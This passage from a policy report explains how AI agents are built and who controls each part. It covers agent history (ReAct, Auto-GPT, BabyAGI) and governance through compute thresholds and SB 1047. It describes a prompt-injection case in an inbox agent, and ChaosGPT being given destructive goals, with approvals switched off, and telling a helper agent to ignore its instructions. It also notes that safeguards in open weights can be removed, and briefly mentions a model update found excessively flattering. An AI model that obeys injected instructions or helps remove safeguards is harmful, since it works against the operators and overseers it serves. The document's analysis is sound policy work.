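# AI Agents Built by Third Parties: How Agent Construction Spread Beyond Model Developers, and What Safety Policy Can Reach

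## The parts of an AI agent and who controls each of them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is complete or something stops it. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text for a person to read, an agent can file an expense claim, edit code or send an email. For years, the word "agent" had too many meanings to be very useful. The programmer Willison crowdsourced 211 definitions before settling, in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), on a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is any function the model can call, such as a web search or a payment form.

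Since 2023, people outside the company that trains a model have been able to build agents with it. Some pay for an API, which gives their account remote access to a model on someone else's servers. Others download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, run and alter. Free software libraries provide much of the rest of the agent. This complicates safety policy because a rule aimed at the model developer reaches only the parts of an agent that the developer controls, which can be nearly all of them or none.

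### Seven parts, several owners

The weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model responds to text. They are stored as a very large file, which does nothing until a service loads it onto suitable chips and passes text through the model. Whoever runs that service can read all the text that goes in or comes out.

The scaffold is the software around the model that runs the loop, stores the history and connects the tools. Many engineers call it a harness, as does *Agent Harness Design* (2026) from Anthropic, the company that trains the Claude models. The tools use credentials, meaning the passwords and access tokens that open the mail, files or bank account of the operator, the person or firm running the agent. Permissions determine which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval and which the scaffold blocks. The operator supplies the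 goal. The scaffold runs on a host machine, with whatever files and network connections that machine has.

Other publications divide an agent into different parts. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists four components (model, harness, tools, environment), while IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore, lists eight, including memory and logging. Separating credentials from tools, and weights from the service that runs them, is useful because different parties often hold them. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial-compliance application that no single party controls. A business writes the control logic and supplies employee data, an outside company provides the model, a cloud company hosts everything, and the agents consult a fraud-scoring service and a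 database of regulations.

### The loop, turn by turn

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "the model never runs anything on its own". It outputs a structured request, other software performs the operation, and the output joins the conversation. In outline:

```
history = instructions + goal
repeat, up to a maximum number of turns:
    reply = model(history, descriptions of the tools)
    add reply to history
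    if reply requests no tool:
        stop                  # finished, refused, or out of space
    for each requested action:
        if permissions allow it, or the operator approves it:
            result = run the action with the operator's credentials
        else:
            result = "not permitted"
        add result to history
```

Suppose someone wants an agent to sort an inbox into bills, family and everything else. The agent may read and move messages freely, needs approval to send one, and must not delete any.

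On the first turn, the scaffold sends the model the instructions, the goal and a description of the mail tools. The model outputs a request to list the unread messages. The scaffold logs into the mail account with a stored token, fetches twelve subject lines and adds them to the history.

On the second turn the model receives the whole history again, now including the subject lines. Ten are obvious but the other two are not, so the model's reply requests their full text, and the scaffold fetches it.

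On the third turn, the model's reply contains twelve tool requests, each naming a message and a folder. The scaffold checks them against the permissions and moves the mail. When it next calls the model, the reply contains a short summary and no tool request, so the loop ends.

The scaffold made every change to the inbox using the operator's credentials, and the model never had access to the mail password. Web search and code execution are exceptions, because Anthropic runs them on its own servers, with their own loop. But the vast majority of tool use on its platform goes through code that customers wrote and run.

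The second turn could also go wrong, because the two opened messages entered the history as text alongside the operator's instructions. If one of them contained an order to forward the last ten emails to a stranger, a vulnerable model might output a request to do so. This is called prompt injection, which is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. What happens next depends on a setting that the model developer may never see. If sending needs approval, the operator gets an unexpected request to forward the emails, but if the operator has switched approvals off, the emails are sent without review.

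The choices of which actions an agent can take and how far it proceeds without a person matter a great deal, and neither is a property of the model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, and grades it by the user's role, from driving every step to only observing. In its example, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and very little power. The worrying combination is many tools and no supervision. IMDA advises giving an agent the least access its task requires, and never more than the person authorising it has. The advice is sound, but only the builder, who assembles the agent, or the operator can act on it.

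### Five ways to obtain an agent

The simplest way to use an agent is to use a model developer's finished product. With ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI controls the model and the scaffold, and hosts the virtual computer where the agent works.

On a hosted agent platform, a company runs the loop and tools on its servers while customers configure the agent. Bodea and colleagues note that Google, Cloudflare, Microsoft, Databricks and Amazon all sell such platforms. The company running the platform doesn't have to own the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines HubSpot's Breeze, where business users fill in templates for agents that run on OpenAI's models. These customers cannot inspect the model, and they may use the agents in ways HubSpot did not anticipate.

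Builders who want more freedom write their own scaffold or download one, then connect it to a model through an API. Many agents that appear to run locally are built this way. A scaffold such as OpenClaw can run on a home computer while its model runs in a developer's data centre.

When a model's weights are open, its developer may play no part in running it. An inference provider, a company that runs models for paying customers, may serve the model instead, or the operator may run both the model and the scaffold on their own hardware, which makes the agent fully local.

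| Route | Who can refuse a request | Who can see the traffic | Who can suspend the account | Who can keep logs | Who can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's finished product | Developer | Developer, often whole sessions | Developer | Developer | Operator or developer |
| Hosted agent platform | Platform and model provider | Platform sees whole runs; model provider sees model calls | Platform; model provider can cut off the platform | Platform and model provider, subject to contract | Operator or platform |
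| API with own scaffold | Developer | Developer sees model calls; operator sees everything | Developer | Operator, and developer subject to contract | Operator; developer only by withholding the model |
| Open weights at an inference provider | Inference provider | Provider sees model calls; operator sees everything | Inference provider | Operator and inference provider | Operator; provider only by withholding the model |
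| Open weights on own machine | No outside party | Operator | No account exists | Operator | Operator |

The table shows who *can* do these things, which is often different from who does. Logs are the clearest example. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can have their content excluded. On Amazon's Bedrock service, which offers other companies' models, AWS's *Data retention* describes a mode in which Amazon neither stores requests and responses nor shares them with the model provider. Willing (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, that Anthropic tried to require retention for its strongest models and then dropped the requirement after large customers objected.

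A developer can keep some control over a closed model that another company serves. For example, Anthropic applies its policies for its most capable models wherever customers use them, including on third-party clouds. When an inference provider downloads open weights, the developer has no comparable control beyond any terms in the licence.

API traffic also gives a provider only a partial view of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company could follow whole workflows in Claude Code, its own coding product, but could not reliably link separate API requests into one agent's session. An API provider handling the inbox agent would receive the subject lines and the requests to move mail, but might not know whether a person had approved those requests or whether the mailbox was real.

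Suspending an API account cuts an agent off from its model but leaves the scaffold, tools and credentials in place, so the operator can plug in another model. Of the 30 prominent agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued, nine openly let users choose among providers. Operators do not always have a good way to stop an agent either. Twenty of the 30 had a documented way to pause or stop, while four ran autonomously with none that the researchers could find.

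The same index found that almost all 30 products relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, which seems to put most of them within reach of three companies. But Staufer and colleagues counted only public products that work with little configuration and no engineering skill. They left out home-made agents, for which that reach is hardest to establish.

### Safeguards inside the model and around it

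Some safeguards are built into the model's weights. The main one is refusal training, which makes a model decline harmful requests. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which this filtering substantially reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, and another in which it did not work.

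Other safeguards operate outside the model. Filters screen inputs and outputs, staff or software look for patterns of misuse, and identity checks and account rules determine who gets access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds rate limits, updated protections and withdrawal to the controls available to a hosting developer, and notes that the developer has none of these controls over a downloaded copy.

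These surrounding safeguards disappear first, because they depend on the developer running the service. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places model access on a spectrum from internal use, through hosted and API access, to full release, where the developer can no longer revoke, monitor or shut down anything. A developer can publish its filters along with the weights, but Casper and colleagues say users can trivially disable them. They also compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), anyone can run released weights on their own computers or cloud accounts,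 and nobody can recall them.

A downloaded model keeps its refusal training until someone changes the weights. Thousands of open-weight text models have versions tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo the protections of any model. The realistic aim is to make removing them difficult. Safeguards can also be weakened by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points to research in which fine-tuning on benign data weakened a model's safety behaviour.

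Refusal training is of limited use for agents because they can also make mistakes on harmless requests, such as misfiling a tax bill when asked to sort an inbox. Anthropic therefore also trains its models to pause and ask when instructions are ambiguous. The rest of the protection has to come from the scaffold, through approval steps, restricted tools and sandboxes (closed environments where mistakes cannot spread). Consumer products usually include some of these protections. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building agents tend to make them optional for the customer. Someone writing their own scaffold has to supply them all.

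### Careful, careless and malicious builders

How much this matters depends on who builds the agent. A careful builder limits permissions, tests the agent and keeps a person involved in consequential steps. A careless builder means no harm but gives the agent access to everything and leaves it unsupervised, while a malicious builder intends harm. Tse and colleagues make a related distinction between accident risks and misuse risks. It is useful because the two need different remedies, since better defaults help careless builders but do nothing to stop malicious ones.

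There is some evidence that safeguards and human involvement are common. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls from its API and judged that 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. A person seemed to be involved in 73%, and only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. These numbers are encouraging but rough. Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The sample also counts calls rather than builders, so a few busy coding agents weigh heavily in it. Human involvement also fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones, where one would most want it.

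An outsider can use prompt injection to misuse an agent that someone else built carefully and in good faith. The agent's account belongs to the victim, so suspending it punishes the wrong person.

Malicious builders have the most reason to consider the differences in the table when choosing a route. Running open weights on their own machine avoids the refusals, logging and suspension they could face with a developer account. The main obstacle is hardware. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to stay concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning such models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Expertise is the weaker barrier, since one person can strip a model's safeguards and share the altered copy with everyone else. Each user still needs computing power, though, and those who cannot buy the hardware must rent it from a company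 that can close their account.

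## 2022 to 2023: outsiders turn chat models into agents

Before 2023, much of the argument about AI agents was over whether anyone needed to build them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed an institute that studied the dangers of machines far smarter than people. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) complained that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool.

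Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. Tools and agents both use data to calculate which action would score highest on some measure, but a tool only displays the answer, while an agent carries it out. His argument depended on two premises: programmers can keep the calculating separate from the acting, as they do in most software, and a machine that only advises would still be extraordinarily useful. He expected that someone might launch an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He proposed security measures to stop such people, since anyone that reckless would probably ignore theories about giving machines good goals.

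Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, made the related argument that buyers would have no compelling reason to want a general agent that rewrites itself, because they care about getting the translation or the spacecraft design. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, AI grows as a collection of services that each do a bounded task, including building new services. Together, these services could eventually do anything a single general-purpose agent could do. Drexler did not object to agents with narrow jobs, and he conceded that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, that the services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and that someone would probably build one unless actively prevented.

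In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern replied to Karnofsky that people would rather be taken to their destination than given directions. Human review is also slow. If it takes half the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. Gwern's other main argument was that acting makes a system more capable, because it can choose what to look up and how long to work on a problem. An agent can always serve as a tool by declining to act, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Since people's preferences differ, some will choose agents whatever everyone else does.

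I think that last, rather modest premise did the most work in 2023.

Gwern had mainly discussed systems trained by trial and error to take actions. The first popular agents came instead from chat models, which were tools in Karnofsky's sense because they produced text for a person to use or ignore. Karnofsky was right that calculating and acting are separable, but this also made the tools easy to turn into agents, because anyone who received a model's text could write a program that acted on it.

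### ReAct and LangChain

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) showed how little was needed to turn a language model into an agent. Earlier researchers had prompted models to reason step by step without looking anything up, or to choose actions with little explicit reasoning. ReAct has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. The model can choose either an available action or a "thought", which can be any piece of text. A thought doesn't affect the outside world, but it stays in the history and so influences the model's next choice.

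In one experiment the model answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. It wrote a thought about what to look up, requested a search, received the first five sentences of an article, wrote down what mattered and searched again. ReAct answered 27.4% of these questions correctly, slightly worse than the 29.4% for reasoning alone. It did much better on tasks that required many actions. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, the best ReAct prompt completed 71% of tasks, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts and 37% for a system trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task.

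Yao and colleagues got these results without training the model, Google's PaLM. They put between one and six worked examples in the prompt instead. This mattered for outsiders because anyone who can use a model can write a prompt for it. The team also released code for doing the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.

The explanation for ReAct's success has held up less well than the loop. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that the gains on tasks like ALFWorld came from examples that closely resembled the task rather than from mixing thoughts with actions. Even swapping in synonyms could hurt performance. If that's right, it was a bad sign for general-purpose agents, whose users would bring tasks that matched no example.

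Yao and colleagues warned that connecting a model to the outside world could lead to harmful actions. They limited their agent to Wikipedia, which it could not edit, and a mock shop, where it could not make real purchases. Within six months, hobbyists were building agents without those limits.

Many of them used LangChain, an agent framework that the programmer Harrison Chase released in October 2022. Chase (2025), in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, writes that it had no company behind it and no grand plan. ChatGPT came out a month later, and LangChain quickly became a default way to build applications on language models. Chase (2024), in *LangChain's Second Birthday*, recalls that its original tagline was about connecting models to outside computation and data. LangChain packaged the routine parts of that job, such as prompt templates, code for passing one prompt's output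 to the next, and connections to models and databases. It also made these parts interchangeable, so a builder could switch to another company's model without rewriting the agent.

### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. On March 30, Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small software company in Edinburgh, uploaded Auto-GPT. The user gave it a goal, and it prompted the model to write a plan, break the plan into smaller tasks and work through them. It could search the web, save notes to files as memory, and start more copies of a model to help.

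BabyAGI appeared at about the same time. Its creator, Yohei Nakajima, was a venture capitalist in Seattle who had seen people use ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder" and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. He told Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, that he was mainly an investor, was new to the code-sharing site GitHub, and was surprised when developers started running his program.

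BabyAGI keeps a queue of tasks, and Belcic and Stryker, in *What is BabyAGI?*, describe a cycle of executing, creating and prioritising them. Suppose the objective is to find a wedding venue for fifty guests:

1. The program takes the first task, perhaps "list suitable venues", and sends it to the model along with the objective and any related results from memory.
2. It stores the model's answer in a vector database, which represents text as lists of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings.
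3. It asks the model what new tasks follow from the answer. The reply might add "check capacities" and "compare prices".
4. It asks the model to put the queue in order, then returns to the first step.

The original version couldn't check venue prices. It asked the model to complete the task in text, so the "result" might be a plausible paragraph about them. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* says that the program can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". Other developers, including a team at LangChain, soon built versions that could use tools.

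By mid-April people were posting videos of agents looking for sales leads, researching products and debugging software. Kahn pointed out that Adept had raised $415 million and Inflection $225 million to build commercial AI assistants. The free programs were far less polished, but they let anyone with an OpenAI account and some patience build an agent. Threat models that assumed only well-funded companies would build agents were now out of date.

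The software was free, but OpenAI charged for every call to the model. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that the most immediate risk was running up a large bill by accident. Kahn also listed fraud, cyberattacks, automated misinformation and unwanted purchases. These concerns were reasonable, though in April 2023 the agents were mostly too unreliable to do any of these things well.

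### ChaosGPT

Someone soon tried to build a malicious agent, though it may have been a stunt. In a video posted on April 5, a user gave a modified Auto-GPT, named ChaosGPT, five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control people through manipulation, and attain immortality. The user also switched on "continuous mode", which let the agent act without approval at each step. According to The Quint, a warning first appeared that the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

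Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) describes what ChaosGPT did next. It searched Google for the most destructive weapons, found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961, and planned to attract followers by tweeting about it. It also started a second agent to research weapons, but that agent replied that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT prompted it to ignore its instructions, and when that failed, went back to Google. Its only effect on the outside world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

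It achieved nothing, partly because it could only search, write files and tweet, which was not enough to get a nuclear weapon. It also planned poorly, mostly finding an alarming fact and then deciding to look for another.

Refusal training gave inconsistent protection. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the program ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official API. The helper agent also used GPT-3.5. So the same family of models declined a request for weapons research in one conversation and planned the destruction of humanity in another. A model that refuses a direct request may still comply when a scaffold supplies the goal in a different form.

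### Why these agents usually failed

Agents given harmless tasks weren't much more successful than ChaosGPT. One person who spent several days with Auto-GPT and BabyAGI found that they failed to stay on task even when writing blog posts from a list. The same models did better in chat, where most of the error correction came from a user who constantly gave hints and asked for another try.

Small errors add up quickly over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one failure ruins the task, then the chance of finishing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 95% of steps right has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of finishing a 20-step task.

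| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

Real agents don't fit the formula exactly, because some mistakes are harmless and an agent can notice and fix others. An agent that repaired four out of every five errors would raise its effective success rate per step from 95% to 99%, and its chance of finishing 20 steps to 82%. But the agents of 2023 were bad at recovering from mistakes, and a mistake that stayed in the history could cause more.

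Loops were a common failure. In a sample of ReAct's wrong answers on the Wikipedia questions, Yao and colleagues attributed 47% to reasoning errors, which included repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model struggled to find a new approach. In a program with no limit on turns, a loop could keep adding charges until the operator noticed.

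Agents also lost track of what they had done. Models of the time could take in only a limited amount of text, so a scaffold had to leave out or compress much of a long history. BabyAGI's database helped, but it retrieved passages that resembled the current task, which aren't always the relevant ones. While comparing venue prices, the agent might never retrieve an earlier note that one guest uses a wheelchair.

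Since 2023, developers have trained models specifically to reason through long problems and to use tools, and agents have become able to read web pages as images. By late 2026 they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Errors still compound over many steps, but agents now make fewer errors per step and recover from them better, which has made much longer tasks possible.

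### What changed minds

The early agents worked badly, but they were so easy to build that they persuaded some people that agents would spread. In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, posted in April 2023, Seth Herd wrote that he had expected prompting a model in a loop to add something like human planning, but not that it would be this easy. BabyAGI had taken about three days to build, with GPT-4 writing all the code. Herd concluded that many people would soon have agents, some of them hostile, and predicted an internet full of bots within a year.

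Replies to the post were divided. One reader, who had been imagining elaborate ways a carefully built AI could go wrong by accident, now thought the question should be whether anyone on the planet could use one to destroy the world on purpose. Another said that alignment researchers had long expected people to use language models this way. A third found ChaosGPT reassuring because it had meandered without making progress toward its goal. Readers responded coldly to Herd's suggestion that the world might eventually need strong global monitoring, including breaking all encryption. One objected that this would break the internet without solving the problem.

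Progress was somewhat slower than Herd expected, according to a later review of *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, mainly because step-by-step reasoning needed special training and agents struggled to read web pages without vision. Developers were also more enthusiastic about improving models than agents. Herd's broader prediction about who would build agents has proved much more accurate.

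Some people saw a safety benefit in this. An agent of this kind has its goals, and often its plans, written in ordinary language, so a person can read them. Herd thought this might make parts of alignment easier. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini went further, arguing that such agents lower the risk of human extinction. That is plausible for an agent that drifts away from what its operator wants. Readability helps less with an agent like ChaosGPT, whose operator could read the whole plan and had requested it.

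This weakened the tool argument, though tools are still possible. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that companies try to make AI more agentic because their users want it. In 2023 some of those users built agents themselves. Karnofsky's fallback, stopping people from launching unsafe agents, was still available in a crude form because Auto-GPT needed OpenAI's API. As one reply to Herd pointed out, OpenAI could ban the account.

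## 2023 to 2025: safety rules are written for model developers

By the middle of 2023 almost anyone with an OpenAI account could build an agent, but only a few companies could train a model good enough to run one. People who wanted safety rules focused on those companies. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors included staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made the fullest early case for this approach. It focused on "frontier" models, general-purpose models capable enough to threaten public safety, perhaps by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

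### Why start with the developers

The argument for regulating model developers is that they are much easier to find than people who misuse models, and they can still reconsider before releasing one. The most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but very little to use, so far more people could misuse one than could make one. Some of those people would be criminals or hostile governments, who are unlikely to cooperate with regulators.

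Anderljung and colleagues thought waiting until after a model's release to act was risky because nobody could reliably predict which dangerous abilities a new model would have, developers could not reliably stop users from getting around safeguards, and capabilities spread fast. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, people had posted the weights publicly, in breach of the terms. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though the resulting model fell short of ChatGPT.

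The paper proposed setting safety standards for developers, making them report what they were training, and perhaps eventually requiring a licence to release a frontier model or even to train one. Developers would test for dangerous capabilities and let outside experts examine the model before deciding whether to release it. The paper considered licensing excessive for the models of 2023.

Anderljung and colleagues considered what outsiders might build, and listed tool use and LangChain among the techniques that could give a model new abilities after release. But they treated the people building agents mostly as customers for the developer to monitor. They advised developers to watch what customers were building, repeat a lighter risk assessment about every three months, and keep the ability to withdraw a model quickly.

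They also acknowledged that the plan depended on training staying expensive. If millions of people could make such models, they wrote, governments might have to put more effort into regulating use and defending against attacks.

### Counting operations

A rule for frontier models needs some way to identify them, preferably before they are trained. Rules have usually relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. Roughly 53,000 of these chips would need to run for a week to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and ten times as many to reach 10²⁶.

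Two amounts of training compute became the main legal thresholds. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required companies to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected the weights and what safety tests had found. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, but the European threshold is in force.

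Compute has several advantages as a test. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud company can check it without learning how the model works. Cheating is hard because using less compute generally produces a worse model. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP also spares small companies, since Anderljung and colleagues estimated that this much compute would cost around $100 million. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts many of the criticisms of compute but says lawmakers rely on it mainly because it is easy to use.

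Heim and Koessler wanted the compute threshold to serve only as a first filter. Regulators would use it to choose which models to examine, and tests of those models would then determine the safeguards. Compute's inaccuracy as a measure of risk is therefore a much weaker objection than the possibility that dangerous models could fall below the threshold.

A fixed compute threshold might miss capable models because training methods keep improving. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three or four each year. At a factor of three, a model that once needed 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 10²⁵ about two years later. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a far higher estimate, which would shorten the two years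 to about seven months. A government could lower its threshold to keep up, but the rules would then cover more and more small developers.

### What tools and scaffolds add

Better training methods still have to go through somebody who trains models. Scaffolds don't, and by late 2023 there was a way to estimate how much they mattered. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, studied what they called post-training enhancements, which include tools, prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning. They expressed the benefit of each as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute a model would have needed to do equally well without the enhancement. The calculation has four steps:

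1. Take a model trained with compute *C* and measure its performance on a task without the enhancement.
2. Measure its performance on the same task with the enhancement.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute that an unenhanced model would need to match the second score.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. Someone then adds a scaffold with a gain of 5 on a certain task, so the model performs that task like one trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the threshold. Its training compute is still 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the model remains below the threshold.

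Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running experiments, for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it. These comparisons often gave only a minimum value for the gain. Most of the enhancements they studied had a gain above 5, and some were above 20.

| Enhancement | Estimated gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
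|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times higher |
| LATS, an agent that explores several courses of action and learns from failures | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
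| Generating 100 answers and having a second model pick the best | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | About 200 times higher |

The LATS result is the most relevant to agents. With this scaffold, GPT-3.5 did better on the programming test than GPT-4 did with simple prompting, even though GPT-4 probably took ten times as much compute to train. A hobbyist who could not train GPT-4 could still run the scaffold by paying for 80 times as much computation on each problem.

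These gains apply only to particular tasks. Toolformer gained nothing at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their methods do best. A huge gain may be only a modest improvement on a test where extra training barely helps, so that matching it through training would take an enormous amount of compute. Nor can the gains simply be multiplied, because Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from combining several enhancements on the same task. The model in the example above is therefore not equivalent to a 4 × 10²⁵ model in general.

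For many agents the number is undefined. No amount of extra training would let a model without tools move an email, so there is no *C′* to estimate. Davidson and colleagues left out several agents for this reason. If anything, this strengthens the objection to thresholds, because the scaffold has added an ability that more training compute could not have supplied.

Regulators could try to address this problem by also counting the compute used after the main training run. A recital in the EU AI Act suggests including fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler disagreed, because fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% as much compute as the original training and many different companies may fine-tune the same model. The dispute hardly matters for scaffolds such as LATS, which used no training compute, so the total would be the same either way.

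The developers' own methods have since moved in a similar direction. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI applied the same measure to early reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Its *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports a gain of about 10 on three science and maths tests. Epoch AI also reported, in an article listed on its *AI software progress* page, that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on later training of a smaller model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that none of the main thresholds counts the computation a model uses when it runs. He still considers them useful for deciding which models to look at first, which is roughly what Heim and Koessler wanted from them.

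### Testing the model with a scaffold attached

Developers can respond by testing models in the form that outsiders will use. Davidson and colleagues recommended giving a model the best available tools and scaffold during safety tests, then treating the result as a minimum, since somebody will probably find a better scaffold later. They also suggested a safety buffer, in which developers introduce protections before the model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

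Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least 10% of the time. A model reached the warning level, which triggered the protections, once it passed half the tasks.

Measuring what a model can do with help is a good answer to the compute objection, but it is hard to know how large the buffer should be. Davidson and colleagues could not say how much combining enhancements would improve a model, and larger models often benefited more from enhancements. A developer that sells access through an API can watch for new scaffolds, test again and restrict the model if necessary. A developer that has released the weights can also test again, but can do little about a bad result.

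Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks that tie stronger protections to a model's capabilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* objects that these frameworks, like the compute thresholds, cover what the developer must do but barely address who else may obtain the capability.

### Dividing the work among three parties

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, was an early attempt to assign responsibility to parties other than the model developer. It divided responsibility among the model developer, the "system deployer" who builds and runs the agent around the model, and the user who starts the agent and gives it a goal.

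"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Several parties could have prevented this, so each can blame another. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have refused to let an unreliable agent spend money. The airline could also have asked a human to confirm the purchase.

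Shavit and colleagues wanted society to agree on basic precautions for each party, so that after an accident people could ask who had failed to take them. At least one person or organisation should be accountable for every direct harm that nobody has compensated. They proposed seven practices:

- The deployer or user checks that the agent is suitable for the task.
- The deployer requires approval for important actions and blocks some actions entirely.
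- The developer gives the model cautious defaults, such as not spending the user's money unnecessarily.
- The deployer shows the user what the agent did and why.
- The deployer or user sets up a second AI system to monitor the first.
- Agents carry identifiers that people can trace to someone responsible, at least in high-stakes dealings.
- The deployer makes sure that the user can always shut the agent down, with the company running the chips as a backstop.

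This works best when the parties are separate businesses that can write contracts, but even then their roles can overlap. If a company builds a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's hosted tools, OpenAI is the model developer and shares the role of deployer. The paper did not settle how to split the duties in such cases, and it explicitly made no recommendation about who should be liable. It suggested that the answer would vary. For example, a doctor using a diagnostic agent in a hospital might bear more responsibility than a patient using a consumer app.

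A hobbyist running Auto-GPT was both deployer and user, so most of the precautions on the list were up to one person, with nobody else to check them. ChaosGPT's operator had deliberately turned off the approval step. Identifiers and compute providers were meant to help with such operators, but both required cooperation from someone outside the agent. The paper also left out protections against hijacking, so it offered little help with prompt injection.

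### SB 1047 and the derivative problem

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to turn these ideas into enforceable duties. The final text, listed in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. In July 2024, the law firm Orrick (2024) noted that no publicly disclosed model exceeded the compute threshold.

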